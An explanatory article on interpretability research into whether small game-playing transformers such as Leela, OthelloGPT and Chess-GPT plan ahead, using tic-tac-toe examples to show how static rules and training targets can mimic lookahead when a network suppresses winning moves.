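# Evidence for lookahead in small transformers: what the suppression of winning moves shows

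## What lookahead means in a transformer that plays a game

Lookahead means computing what would happen after a possible move and using the result to choose what to play. Chess programs have done this since the 1950s because programmers wrote the procedure into them. A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, has no such procedure written in. It receives a position, or a record of the moves so far, and returns a score for every possible move. It learns how to compute those scores only through training.

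Researchers who study small transformers that play board games sometimes find a component that lowers the score of a winning move, meaning one that immediately wins the game for the player who makes it. They also find penalties on moves that leave the opponent a winning reply. The question is whether such penalties show that the network plans several moves ahead. The network may penalise a move that hands the opponent a win because it has worked out the reply, and may penalise its own winning move because it is giving up a quick win for a later gain. But a fixed reaction to a pattern on the current board can produce the same penalties.

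The dispute is part of a larger one about whether networks learn algorithms such as lookahead or rely on big collections of heuristics. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) asked this question in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, and suggested that the answer could help people anticipate what future networks will be able to do. They chose chess partly because people already know how to write a chess engine, and so know what kind of reasoning to look for inside a network. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (2025) also asks whether a network can chain together a long sequence of moves or depends mainly on short-term patterns.

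Some of the interest comes from AI safety. In Filan's interview *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*, Jenner said that people who study existential risk worry about models that can search or plan internally, and that a general method for detecting and locating such planning would be useful. Jenner made only modest claims about how far the chess work goes towards such a method, since planning in a language model might look quite different. The method would also have to avoid false alarms. If a simple board pattern can lower the score of a winning move, a test that counts every such penalty as planning will wrongly detect planning in networks that do none.

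### From a board to a probability for each move

A transformer divides its input into units called tokens and turns each one into a vector, a list of numbers. Game-playing transformers take one of two kinds of input. In the chess network that Jenner and colleagues studied, a version of Leela Chess Zero, each of the 64 squares is a token. In OthelloGPT, a transformer that predicts legal moves in the board game Othello, each token is a past move, much as each token in a language model is a piece of a word. The second kind of network must also reconstruct the board from the list of moves before it can apply any rule about the board.

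The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. *From Zero to (Mechanistic) Interpretability* (2025), a beginner's introduction, describes the standard layout, in which each layer has an attention block and an MLP block (a small feed-forward network). Both blocks connect to the residual stream, the running vector to which every block adds its output. Attention moves information between tokens. For each token, it computes a set of weights over the tokens and brings in a weighted mix of their contents, so the vector for an empty corner can include information about the other squares in its row.

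The MLP block works on each token separately and consists of neurons. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream and passes it through a nonlinear function to get its activation, $a$. It then adds $a\,w$ to the residual stream, where $w$ is a fixed vector learned in training. Only $a$ changes from position to position, so a neuron whose $w$ points against a particular move lowers that move's score whenever $a$ is positive, regardless of what caused the activation.

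After the last layer, an output step converts the final vectors into one raw score per move, the logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of move $i$, and the sum runs over all the moves. Suppose three moves have logits of 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. If a neuron subtracts 2 from the first logit, the probabilities become about 21%, 58% and 21%, so the second move is now the most likely even though its logit has not changed.

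The move probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. In the example, adding 2 to the logits of the second and third moves gives the same probabilities as subtracting 2 from the logit of the first. A component can therefore penalise a winning move without lowering that move's logit, and a component that lowers every logit equally penalises nothing. Anyone who reports a penalty has to compare how the component changes the winning move's logit with how it changes the logits of the alternatives.

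A forward pass is one run of the transformer from input to output, and it uses the same number of layers for every position, easy or hard. Conventional engines can vary how deeply they search. Plaat (2020), in *Learning to Play*, describes iterative deepening, in which a program searches to a shallow depth, then one level deeper, and so on until its time runs out. Each transformer layer can process many squares and moves in parallel, so the fixed number of layers limits the length of a chain of steps in which each step needs the result of the one before.

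Strong engines often get around the limit by using an external search program that calls a network many times. Leela normally plays this way, but Jenner and colleagues left out the external search so that any lookahead they found had to happen within a single forward pass.

"Small" covers a wide range of sizes in this research. The smallest models are toy transformers with a single layer, which have only one round of attention and one round of MLP computation. OthelloGPT has about 25 million parameters, the numbers that training sets. The Leela network has 15 layers and 109 million parameters, roughly the size of the smallest GPT-2 language model. Gundawar, Li and Bertsekas (2024), in *Superior Computer Chess with Model Predictive Control, Reinforcement Learning, and Rollout*, call a chess network of 270 million parameters "huge-size", a fair description for a program that evaluates chess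 positions but not for a language model. Lookahead in the largest of these networks is little evidence of lookahead in a one-layer toy, which has far less room for a chain of steps.

### Plies, threats, forks and minimax

A single tic-tac-toe board is enough to show the game terms. In the position below, it is X's turn, and the numbers mark the empty squares.

```
 X | 2 | O
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
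---+---+---
 7 | 8 | X
```

A ply is one move by one player. Counting starts from the current position, so X's move now is ply 1, O's reply is ply 2, and X's next move is ply 3. A threat is a winning move that a player could make if it were their turn. O has a threat at square 7, where a mark would complete the diagonal from the top right corner. X has no winning move at ply 1, because O's mark in the centre blocks the line between X's two corners.

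If X plays anywhere except 7, O can win at ply 2. If X plays 7, it blocks the diagonal and threatens to win at both 4 (down the left side) and 8 (along the bottom). A move that makes two threats at once is called a fork. O cannot win at ply 2 or block both threats, so X can complete a line at ply 3.

Minimax is the procedure that scores a move by assuming that both players make their best replies from then on. Give a finished game the value +1 if X has won, −1 if O has won and 0 for a draw. Then work backwards. A position with X to move takes the highest value among the positions X can reach, and a position with O to move takes the lowest value among those O can reach:

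$$V(s) = \begin{cases} \max_m V(s_m) & \text{if X is to move in } s \\ \min_m V(s_m) & \text{if O is to move in } s \end{cases}$$

where $s_m$ is the position after move $m$. In the example, every reply to square 7 leads to a win for X, so the move scores +1. Every other move scores −1, because O can pick the reply that wins. The position itself is therefore worth +1 to X.

The computation this procedure requires grows quickly with depth, since a search to depth $d$ with $w$ moves available at each turn reaches about $w^d$ final positions. Tic-tac-toe is still small enough to search completely. Plaat gives 5,478 legal positions, or 765 after removing rotations and reflections, so a researcher can compute the correct value of every position and compare a network's choices with those values. But good play is weaker evidence of lookahead in such a small game, because a network could in principle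 store an answer for each position and compute nothing about the future.

The full game tree of chess is too large to search, so programs stop at some depth and apply an evaluation function, typically a weighted sum of features such as the number and value of the pieces. Plaat describes such a function as static. It scores one position as it stands and cannot account for the effects of later captures and other tactics, so programs combine it with search.

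### Lookahead, search and static rules

X could find square 7 by running minimax or by following a rule that takes much less computation: if the opponent holds two squares of a line and the third is empty, play the third. The rule depends only on the marks already on the board, not on O's reply, the fork or the win at ply 3. Both methods raise the score of 7 and lower the scores of the other moves, so we can't tell from this position which one a player is using.

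A static rule makes a move more or less likely based on a pattern in the current board, without representing any later position. Lookahead requires the player to compute something about later plies and use it to choose the current move. The second requirement is needed because a network might carry information about its probable next move that never affects its output. Search is lookahead that compares several possible continuations by a general procedure, such as minimax. A player that follows one forced line to its end and then plays the line's first move is using lookahead but not search, because it doesn't compare lines.

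Jenner told Filan that the chess team would ideally have found a clear search tree in the network. They had to settle for a broader finding, that the network represents specific moves it is likely to make a little later and uses them to decide its current move. At least two algorithms fit that description. One starts from a desirable future move, such as a checkmate, and works back to the move that prepares it. The other takes each candidate move in turn and examines the follow-ups. The experiments did not distinguish between these algorithms, and Jenner and colleagues state in their paper that they did not test whether the network compares different lines of play, which they would call search.

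Static rules can be more elaborate than the blocking rule. Jenner and colleagues point out that a chess network might play knight forks purely because of their geometric pattern. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) used decision trees, which are branching sequences of simple tests, to identify MLP neurons that encode rule-based game logic.

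A pattern whose consequences run over several moves is harder to classify. The forum post *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* gives an example. A network may learn that moving a knight to g6 is often right when the enemy king is in the corner on h8, another piece covers the king's escape square, and a rook or queen can move to the h-file. The knight move begins a combination, but the network can choose it from the current arrangement of the pieces. Under the definition above, such a pattern is a static rule as long as the network represents none of the later positions, however many plies the combination lasts.

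The terms for lookahead depth are also ambiguous. Gundawar and colleagues use "half-step" for the player's own move and "one-step lookahead" for that move plus the opponent's reply, followed by an evaluation. Other writers would call the player's move alone one step. In ordinary chess usage a full move is a turn by each side, but Jenner and colleagues use "move" for a single ply, and the move they describe as "2 turns ahead" is the third in the sequence, ply 3. A report that a network "looks one step ahead" may therefore refer to ply 1 or to ply 2, and only ply 2 involves the opponent. Counting plies from the current position avoids this ambiguity.

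### Looking inside the network

Four techniques do most of the work in the experiments on these networks.

Direct logit attribution measures how much one component's output adds to or subtracts from a given logit. In the simplest designs, the researcher multiplies the neuron's contribution, $a\,w$, by the output weights for a move. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, points out that this captures only the direct effect and misses the component's effects through later layers.

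Ablation means removing a component, or replacing its output with a neutral value such as zero or an average, and measuring what changes. This captures the indirect effects that direct attribution misses. But it can also put the network into a state that never arose in training, which alone may cause odd behaviour.

Activation patching copies an internal activation from a run on one position into a run on another. For example, a researcher might run the model on a board with a threat and on a nearly identical board without it, copy one neuron's activation from one run into the other, and see whether the move probabilities change. If they do, the activation carries information about the difference between the two boards, and the model's output depends on that activation.

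A probe is a simple model trained to read information, such as the move after next, from a network's activations. A successful probe shows that the information is present in a readable form, but not that the network uses it. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend using probes to generate hypotheses, which causal interventions then have to confirm.

Interventions can also mislead, as they did in a recent case involving the kind of component at issue here. A series of posts examined Maia 3, a chess transformer that imitates human players of a chosen skill level. The first post, *When does a chess transformer see a knight fork*, reported that the logit for knight forks settles after the attention block of layer 5. The investigators then gathered causal evidence that one of that layer's attention heads, the units that carry out attention in parallel, was a fork detector. *Fork around and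 find out part 3* withdrew that reading. After testing the head on positions built for the purpose, it concluded that the head scores knight moves by how much they threaten, and that its main effect is to suppress the pointless ones.

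## Stating how many moves ahead a penalty on winning moves requires

"The network penalises winning moves" can mean either that the network lowers the score of a move that would win it the game at once, or that it lowers the score of a move that would let the opponent win on the next turn. The first penalty concerns ply 1, because a researcher can check whether a move wins just by playing it, while the second concerns ply 2, because the researcher must also try the opponent's replies.

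These depths count the plies that someone has to play out before the result appears on the board. The network may reach the same answer with less computation, and a few hand-built neurons can produce either penalty without representing any later position.

### Lowering the network's own win

Lookahead gives a tic-tac-toe player no reason to avoid an immediate win. Minimax assigns a win +1, the highest possible value, so searching further can at best find another winning move. In the board below, it is X's turn, and the squares are numbered 1 to 9 from left to right and top to bottom.

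```
 X | X | 3
---+---+---
 4 | O | 6
---+---+---
 7 | 8 | O
```

Square 3 wins at once. Squares 4 and 7 each create a fork and so win at ply 3. Square 6 leads to a draw with best play. Square 8 loses, because O blocks at 3 and then threatens both 6 and 7.

Suppose a network lowers the score of square 3. If it has computed the later plies and treats early and late wins as equally good, the lost probability should go to squares 4 and 7. If squares 6 and 8 gain as much, the network is giving up wins, which computing the later plies would have prevented.

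Completing a line in tic-tac-toe ends the game, but in games where play continues after a gain, lookahead can justify turning the gain down. In Dots and Boxes, players take turns drawing the edges of a grid and score each box they complete. Garrido Merchán (2026), in *Zero-Shot Weight-Space Programming Across a Difficulty-Graded Ladder of Two-Player Games*, notes that declining a box is sometimes strictly better, because it forces a more favourable split of the remaining boxes. A penalty on taking a box could therefore reflect calculation about later plies.

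Large networks also penalize winning moves. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examined Leela with the logit lens, a technique that decodes an intermediate layer as if it were the last one. In puzzles with a single clearly winning move, the middle layers often ranked that move first, but the final output favored another. This happened even with immediate checkmates. In these puzzles Leela still represented the later moves of the correct line, and those representations had causal effects. The paper attributes the override to learned priors, which depend on the training data. Leela therefore had lookahead and still penalized the winning move, so the penalty would have been a poor guide to whether it had lookahead.

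### Lowering moves that let the opponent win

Looking two plies ahead gives a player a reason to avoid moves that let the opponent win. But in tic-tac-toe a player's own mark can never help the opponent complete a line, so every winning reply is a threat that was already on the board before the player moved. If O's only threat is at square $c$, every move by X lets O win unless it takes $c$ or wins the game for X. A rule that finds O's threats on the current board therefore picks out the same moves as a two-ply search.

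A penalty on $c$ itself, by contrast, would mean that the network is failing to block, because $c$ is where the opponent would win. Anyone reporting that a network "suppresses the winning square" has to state whose win they mean, since the two cases call for opposite judgements of the network's play.

In some other games, a move can create a winning move for the opponent. In Connect Four, pieces fall to the lowest free space in a column, so each move opens the space above it. Garrido Merchán counts the trap directly above a played piece as a two-move tactic. A static rule can still detect this trap by checking whether the opponent would complete a line by playing just above the candidate move.

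### Two neurons built by hand

Take a line made up of squares $a$, $b$ and $c$. Let $\text{own}(a)$ be 1 if the player to move has a mark on $a$ and 0 otherwise, and let $\text{empty}(c)$ be 1 if $c$ is free and 0 otherwise. The following neuron detects a win at $c$:

$$n = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\text{own}(a) + \text{own}(b) + \text{empty}(c) - 2\big)$$

ReLU is a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. If all three conditions hold, the sum is 3 and the neuron's activation is 1. Otherwise, the sum is at most 2 and the activation is 0. The neuron therefore fires only when a mark on $c$ would complete the line. In Garrido Merchán's general version, a neuron that adds up $k$ yes-or-no conditions and subtracts $k-1$ fires only when every condition holds.

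In the board above, $a$ and $b$ are squares 1 and 2, and $c$ is square 3. Suppose the five legal moves start with equal logits, so that each has a probability of 20%, and suppose the neuron's output vector subtracts 4 from the logit of $c$. Then

$$p_c = \frac{e^{-4}}{e^{-4} + 4} \approx 0.005$$

The probability of the winning move falls from 20% to about 0.5%, and the probability of each other move rises to about 25%. The network now plays square 8, which loses, as often as square 4, which wins. An observer would see a strong, reliable penalty on winning moves, although the whole calculation only checks three squares of the current board.

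The blocking neuron has the same form, with the opponent's marks in place of the player's own:

$$m = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(\text{opp}(a) + \text{opp}(b) + \text{empty}(c) - 2\big)$$

Suppose this one adds 4 to the logit of $c$. If the five logits again start out equal, the probability of the block becomes $e^4/(e^4+4)$, or about 93%, and each of the other four moves drops from 20% to 1.7%. Those four moves let the opponent win, so the network avoids them without having computed any reply.

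Tic-tac-toe has eight lines, and any of the three squares in a line could be the empty one, so 24 neurons can cover every possible win and another 24 can cover every block. A single MLP layer can hold all 48, even in a toy model.

If a mark on $c$ would complete two lines at once, two of these neurons fire and the penalty doubles from 4 to 8, though the win is worth no more. If the network penalised the move because it had computed that the game would end, there would be no reason for the penalty to double, so doubling would suggest a static rule. But Garrido Merchán shows how a few extra ReLU steps can turn a count into a yes or no, so a static rule could also keep the penalty at 4, and the absence of doubling would not be evidence of lookahead.

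### Choosing a baseline for suppression

The blocking neuron raises one logit and lowers none, but it can also reasonably be said to suppress the four moves that let the opponent win. Both descriptions are correct because the probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. A constant shift, which adds the same number $k$ to every logit, multiplies the top and bottom of the softmax fraction by $e^k$, which cancels. Raising the block by 4 therefore gives the same probabilities as lowering each of the other moves by 4. "Suppression" has no definite meaning until the researcher names a baseline, and the size of the effect depends on that choice. For example, the neuron changes the raw logit of a move that fails to block by 0, but the move loses 1 point relative to the average change in the other four logits and 4 points relative to the block alone.

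Published studies differ in how they use logits. *Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation* (2025) works only with differences between logits, on the grounds that nothing else affects the output. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) treats a move's logit as meaningful whatever happens to the logits of other moves. It ablates each attention head in turn and records the absolute change in a single move's logit. This is a reasonable way to find which layers matter for a move, but the absolute change doesn't distinguish heads that suppress the move from heads that promote it.

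*Fork around and find out part 3* reports signed logit changes for Maia 3. Removing the attention head raised the logit of bad knight moves that attack nothing by 0.78 on average, and of those that attack something by 0.27. Whether this made the moves that attack nothing more likely depends on how the logits of the other moves in the same positions changed. The post gives a partial check, since removing the head changed the logit of pawn forks by only 0.10. But those forks came from other positions, so they don't show what happened to the alternatives to these knight moves.

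For a penalty on winning moves, the most useful baseline is a particular alternative, such as the best move that does not win at once. The difference between two logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities:

$$z_i - z_j = \ln\frac{p_i}{p_j}$$

If removing a component changes this difference, it has changed how strongly the network prefers one move to the other, because shifting both moves' scores by the same amount would leave the difference unchanged.

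A trained Sudoku network contains a neuron similar to the hand-built ones, and the baseline matters there too. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) found that when a cell had only one valid digit left, that digit almost always had the highest of the cell's nine logits before the last MLP block (98.77% of about 1.07 million cases). A neuron in the last block then fired when a cell had one candidate left and raised all nine of its logits by the same amount, so the neuron did not help choose the digit. It shifted probability to that cell from all the others, which would look like suppression to someone who examined only the other cells.

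One method for labeling neurons in language models has a built-in baseline. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues, 2024) uses direct logit attribution to measure each neuron's effect on every token's logit. A prediction neuron raises the logits of a small set of related tokens and has little effect on most others, while a suppression neuron lowers the logits of such a set. The sign of the skewness, which measures how lopsided the distribution of effects is, distinguishes the two types. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (2026) uses the same test.

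Skewness is calculated from distances to the mean, so adding a constant to every value does not change it. Over the five legal moves, the neuron that lowers a win by 4 has a skewness of −1.5. The blocking neuron has a skewness of +1.5, and so does a neuron that lowers the other four moves by 4. Skewness thus gives the same label to these last two neurons, which have the same effect on the probabilities.

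Gurnee and colleagues also found that suppression neurons become much more common at the very end of the network, and that they fire far more often when the next token belongs to the set they suppress. For example, a neuron that lowers the probability of years tends to fire just before a year. The researchers suggest that such neurons fire when a year is plausible but not certain, and that several neurons with partly independent errors combine to give a better-calibrated estimate. A neuron that fires on winning moves and lowers their scores could likewise be correcting overconfidence without stopping the network from choosing the win.

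Another kind of neuron can lower a winning move's probability without detecting that the move wins. Just before the output step, the GPT-2 models rescale the residual stream to a standard size. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that writes a large vector with almost no direct effect on any logit. When they fixed its activation at high values, the rescaling shrank the rest of the residual stream, which flattened the probabilities and left the ranking of the correct token mostly unchanged. If a winning move's logit is 4 above each of four alternatives, its probability is 93%. Halving all the logits cuts it to 65%. To rule out this explanation, a researcher has to check whether the component also lowers the probability of moves that the network strongly favours for other reasons.

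### Four positions, from one ply to four

The boards below each require one more ply than the one before. The board for depth 1 is the one already used above.

```
 Depth 1: win     Depth 2: block   Depth 3: fork    Depth 4: avoid

a fork
  X | X | 3        X | 2 | O        X | O | 3        X | 2 | 3
 ---+---+---      ---+---+---      ---+---+---      ---+---+---
  4 | O | 6        4 | O | X        4 | X | 6        4 | O | 6
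 ---+---+---      ---+---+---      ---+---+---      ---+---+---
  7 | 8 | O        7 | 8 | 9        7 | 8 | O        7 | 8 | X

  X to move        X to move        X to move        O to move
```

A program that searches a fixed number of plies and scores unfinished games as draws would need one ply to find the win at 3 on the depth-1 board. On the depth-2 board, one ply would give every move the same score, because X can't win yet. The program would need a second ply to find that O wins at 7 unless X goes there.

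On the depth-3 board, neither side has a threat, so looking two plies ahead reveals no win for either side. X creates threats at 3 and 4 by playing square 7, or at 6 and 7 by playing square 4. O can block only one of the two threats, so X wins at ply 3. The other three moves lead to draws with best play.

The depth-4 board is the hardest, because the mistake looks like a strong move. O holds the centre and X holds opposite corners, 1 and 9. If O takes corner 3, it threatens to complete the diagonal at 7. X has to block at 7, which creates threats at 4 and 8. O can block only one of them at ply 3, and X completes the other line at ply 4. By symmetry, O also loses by taking 7.

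If O takes an edge, say 2, it threatens 8. X blocks at 8 and threatens 7. O blocks at 7 and threatens 3, X blocks at 3 and threatens 6, and O blocks at 6 and threatens 4. X then blocks at 4, filling the board for a draw. The other edges are equivalent by symmetry. In both the corner and edge lines, O makes a threat and X is forced to block it, so the two moves look equally good until the fourth ply.

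A network that plays all four boards correctly has not thereby shown four plies of lookahead, because static rules can cover each case. This neuron detects the fork at 7 on the depth-3 board:

$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\text{own}(1) + \text{own}(5) + \text{empty}(3) + \text{empty}(4) + \text{empty}(7) - 4\big)$$

More urgent rules must override the fork neuron. If O's marks were on 6 and 9, the neuron would still fire, but O would win at 3 before X could use the fork. Garrido Merchán gives each kind of move a weight at least a hundred times that of the kind ranked below it, so a block always outweighs a fork. Using that scheme, a large language model wrote the weights of networks that play whole games without search.

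Mishra, Liu and colleagues (2025) used a similar order of priority to produce the answer key for *TTT-Bench*, a set of tic-tac-toe-style puzzles for language models. Their program looks first for a winning move, then for a square where the opponent would win, then for a move that creates two threats (a fork). It has no further categories, such as one for avoiding an opponent's fork.

For the depth-4 board, a static rule could lower a corner whenever the opponent holds 1 and 9 and the player holds the centre. A neuron for corner 7 would be

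$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\text{opp}(1) + \text{opp}(9) + \text{own}(5) + \text{empty}(7) - 3\big)$$

This works on the first move but fails two plies later. After O plays 2 and X blocks at 8, O must take corner 7 or lose on X's next move. All the conditions still hold, so the neuron subtracts 4 from that move's score. If the blocking neuron adds 4, the two cancel, and O blocks only about a third of the time.

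One way to repair the static rule is to give blocks a larger weight. Another is to add conditions until the neuron fires only when all six other squares are empty. The neuron then checks all nine squares and recognises a single position, so the rule has become a memorised answer. Training could add such exceptions gradually. The forum discussion *What is the difference between multi-move pattern recognition and lookahead/search?* describes a network that at first plays its knight move to g6 even in some positions where the combination fails, and learns the exceptions over time. As a network learns more exceptions, its play differs from that of a network with lookahead in fewer positions.

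A network could also combine lookahead with static rules. On the depth-4 board, it could look ahead two plies to X's reply at 7 and then recognise the two threats as a pattern. So the depth of a position is the number of plies needed by a player who has no such patterns, and a network that solves it may have looked ahead four plies, two or none.

### What each explanation predicts

Correct play on these boards fits several explanations, so evidence from the neurons and from interventions is needed to help decide between them. If static rules are responsible, a short description of the current board should predict when the neurons fire. Singh and colleagues found this for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one layer of OthelloGPT. For each of these neurons, a compact decision tree explained more than 70% of the variation in activation. When they ablated the neurons for a given pattern, the network's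 predictions of legal moves along that pattern suffered about five to ten times more than its predictions along control patterns. Those neurons concern which moves are legal, so they show that a transformer can learn static rules, but not how OthelloGPT would choose a good move.

Lookahead also requires information about a later ply to affect the current choice. Jenner and colleagues found evidence of this in Leela, where activations on the squares of future moves had unusually large causal effects on the output.

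Individual neurons may look much the same under both explanations. A commenter on the forum post *othellogpt learned a bag of heuristics* gives the example of a standard circuit that adds numbers in a fixed number of steps. If a neural network contained that circuit, each neuron would perform a simple Boolean operation, and none of them alone would reveal an algorithm for addition. The win detector can be turned into part of a lookahead circuit in the same way:

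$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(\text{own}(a) + \text{planned}(b) + \text{empty}(c) - 2\big)$$

Here $\text{planned}(b)$ is 1 if earlier layers represent $b$ as a candidate for the network's move at ply 1. The neuron now detects a win that would be available at $c$ at ply 3 if the opponent did not block it. It does the same arithmetic as the static version and differs only in where one input comes from. To tell the two apart, a researcher has to trace that input to its source and change it without changing the board.

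The table sets out what each explanation predicts in its pure form.

| Explanation | Behaviour | Neurons | Interventions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static rule | The penalty appears whenever the pattern is on the board, including positions where it is a mistake. A lowered win loses probability to good and bad moves alike. | A few squares of the current board predict the activation. | Removing the neuron affects positions with that pattern and few others. Changing squares outside the pattern has little effect. |
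| Depth-2 lookahead | The network takes wins and blocks threats even in unfamiliar positions. It has no preference for making forks or avoiding them. | Some activations carry the opponent's reply to a particular candidate move. | Changing the represented reply changes the score of the candidate move while the board stays the same. |
| Deeper lookahead | The network makes and avoids forks even where the usual pattern misleads. If it passes up an immediate win, it chooses another move that still wins. | Some activations carry moves at ply 3 or later, and depend on the moves expected before them. | Disrupting the represented later move changes the choice at ply 1. |
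| Memorised answers | Play is good on positions from training and unreliable on new ones, including simple wins and blocks. | Neurons respond to whole positions. Changing one irrelevant square can silence them. | Removing a neuron harms a few particular positions that need not share a pattern. |

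## Checking whether training alone explains the penalty

Before examining a network's internals, researchers can test whether training alone explains its penalty on winning moves. Training pushes the network's outputs towards a target, and researchers can often calculate the probability that this target assigns to a winning move. If that probability is low, a network that penalises the move may simply have learned its task.

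Networks that output move probabilities usually train to reduce the cross-entropy loss. For one position, this is

$$L = -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$$

where $p_i$ is the network's probability for move $i$, and $q_i$ is the target probability, averaged over all the training examples of that position. The loss is lowest when $p_i = q_i$ for every move, so a perfect learner reproduces the target. For a winning move $w$ and an alternative $a$, the part of a penalty that the target leaves unexplained is

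$$\Delta = \ln\frac{q_w}{q_a} - (z_w - z_a)$$

If $\Delta$ is zero, the network favors $w$ over $a$ by exactly the same margin as in its training data. If $\Delta$ is positive, the network undervalues the win, and something other than the training data must be responsible. The cause could be lookahead, too little training, or too few neurons. The comparison has to use the network's complete output, because one neuron may lower a move's score by 2 while another raises it by 2.

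The depth-1 board shows how much the target matters. X wins at once by playing square 3, wins at ply 3 by playing square 4 or 7, draws with square 6 and loses with square 8. The table gives the probabilities a perfect learner would assign to these moves under different targets.

| Training target | Square 3 | Squares 4 and 7, each | Square 6 | Square 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform over legal moves | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
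| Uniform over complete games | 1.3% | 23% | 27% | 27% |
| Imitation of careful players and beginners | 24% | 19% | 19% | 19% |
| Minimax labels, ties shared equally | 33% | 33% | 0% | 0% |
| Reward from self-play | any share | any share | 0% | 0% |

### Learning only the legal moves

AlphaToe, a one-layer tic-tac-toe transformer from 2025, was trained to spread probability evenly over the legal moves and to signal when the game is over. A model that did this perfectly would give each of the five legal squares 20%, so any penalty on square 3 is an error. Training can't have rewarded the penalty as a strategy, because the loss doesn't depend on who wins.

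Training should remove a large penalty on the winning move, because lowering that move's logit by 4 raises the loss on this board from 1.61 to 2.19. But lowering it by 0.5 adds only about 0.02, so a small penalty could survive training, especially in a one-layer network that uses the same neurons for several jobs.

The end-of-game call also gives such a network a reason to detect lines, though no reason to plan. Consider a hypothetical neuron that counts X's marks on the line $a$, $b$, $c$, where $x(a)$ is 1 if X holds $a$ and 0 otherwise:

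$$\mathrm{ReLU}\big(x(a) + x(b) + x(c) - 1.5\big)$$

The neuron's activation is 1.5 when the line is complete and 0.5 when X holds two of its squares. Suppose each unit of activation raises the end-of-game logit and lowers the logits of $a$, $b$ and $c$ by 2. This helps when the line is complete, because the game is over and all three squares are occupied. When only $a$ and $b$ hold marks, the neuron still correctly lowers the logits of those two illegal moves, but it also lowers the logit of the winning move at $c$ by 1. On the depth-1 board, that would cut the probability of the win from 20% to about 8%. The penalty would be a side effect of learning which moves are legal and when the game ends.

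The effect of training also depends on how the random games were generated. If each move is chosen at random from the legal ones, all legal moves are equally likely. If the training set instead gives equal weight to every possible complete game, winning moves are rare, because a winning move ends the game and so appears in very few of them. Of the 79 complete games that continue from the depth-1 board, only one plays the winning move, square 3. Another 18 continue with square 4, 21 with 6, 18 with 7 and 21 with 8. A perfect learner trained on equally weighted games would therefore give the winning move a probability of 1/79, or 1.3%, and put its logit 2.9 below those of the forks.

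This target even favours the drawing and losing squares over the forks, since a fork leads to earlier wins and so leaves fewer possible continuations. A network that only reproduced the number of games following each move would therefore appear to avoid wins, including wins two plies later.

Dataset descriptions don't always make clear which method the researchers used. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, describes OthelloGPT's synthetic training games as "uniformly sampled from the Othello game tree", which could mean either method. The choice matters less in Othello, where most games continue until the board is nearly full, than in tic-tac-toe, where a game can end after five plies.

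### Imitating players who miss wins

A network that learns to imitate players should give a winning move a low probability if those players often miss it. Positions with a win available also tend to come from weak play, because the opponent has usually just failed to block.

Suppose half the training games are between careful players and half are between beginners who move at random. One move before the depth-1 board, O has one mark, there are six empty squares, and O must block at 3. Careful players fail to block 5% of the time, and spread these mistakes evenly over the other five squares. If 1,000 games from each group reach that position, about 10 careful games and 167 beginner games continue to the depth-1 board.

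Careful players then take the win 95% of the time, and beginners 20%. Together they take it in about 43 of 177 games, or 24%. A network trained only on careful players would put the winning move's logit 4.3 above each alternative, while a network trained on both groups would put it only 0.25 above. Neither network has to compute a later ply to produce these gaps.

In this example, the win is still the most likely move. If the beginners instead take the win only 10% of the time and choose square 7 40% of the time, a perfect learner gives the win 15% and square 7 38%. It then ranks a winning move below a fork because it is copying the beginners, though a network that delayed the win on purpose might produce the same ranking.

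If the network sees the earlier moves, it can also estimate which kind of player it is imitating. If those moves make it 90% likely that X is a beginner who moves at random, the network should assign the winning move a probability of 27.5%. If they make it 90% likely that X is careful, that probability should be 87.5%. The board and all its future plies are the same in both cases, so a penalty that changes with the history points to imitation.

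Karvonen's 2024 Chess-GPT experiments gave an early example of a network that adjusts its play in this way. Karvonen trained two transformers, with 8 and 16 layers, on 16 million human games from the chess site Lichess. The models learned to predict the next character of the written game record, so training rewarded them for predicting the players' mistakes as well as their good moves.

Karvonen then tested whether a probe could use the model's activations to classify White's skill as an Elo rating, the standard measure of chess strength, below 1550 or above 2050. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the 16-layer model, compared with 69.3% on a randomly initialised network of the same size. Its accuracy peaked at the final layer, while probes for the pieces on the board did best earlier. Karvonen suggested that the model works out possible moves and player skill in parallel, and that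 the skill estimate influences the choice of move in the last layers.

To test whether the skill information affected play, Karvonen averaged the model's activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak players. Adding the resulting vector to the activations should make the model play like a stronger player, and subtracting it should do the opposite. The table shows the 16-layer model's results against the weakest level of the chess engine Stockfish, over 5,000 games per setting, with a draw counted as half a win.

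| Starting position | No change | Skill vector added | Skill vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

The random starts explain why the vector helped so much in the second row. Twenty random moves look like weak play, and the probe classified 99.4% of such games as low-skill. In *Manipulating Chess-GPT's World Model*, a blog post about these experiments, Karvonen argued that a good predictor should continue such a game with weak moves. Adding the skill vector recovered about half of the lost performance. The post leaves open whether the other half was not recovered because the model could not handle unfamiliar positions or because the intervention was crude.

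Win rates don't show how often Chess-GPT missed an immediately winning move, so the link between weak play and lower scores for winning moves is an inference. The experiments also don't settle whether the model looks ahead. Karvonen's earlier post, *A Chess-GPT Linear Emergent World Representation*, proposed searching for an internal tree search as future work. But the results show that a network can play below its ability because its training target is weaker play.

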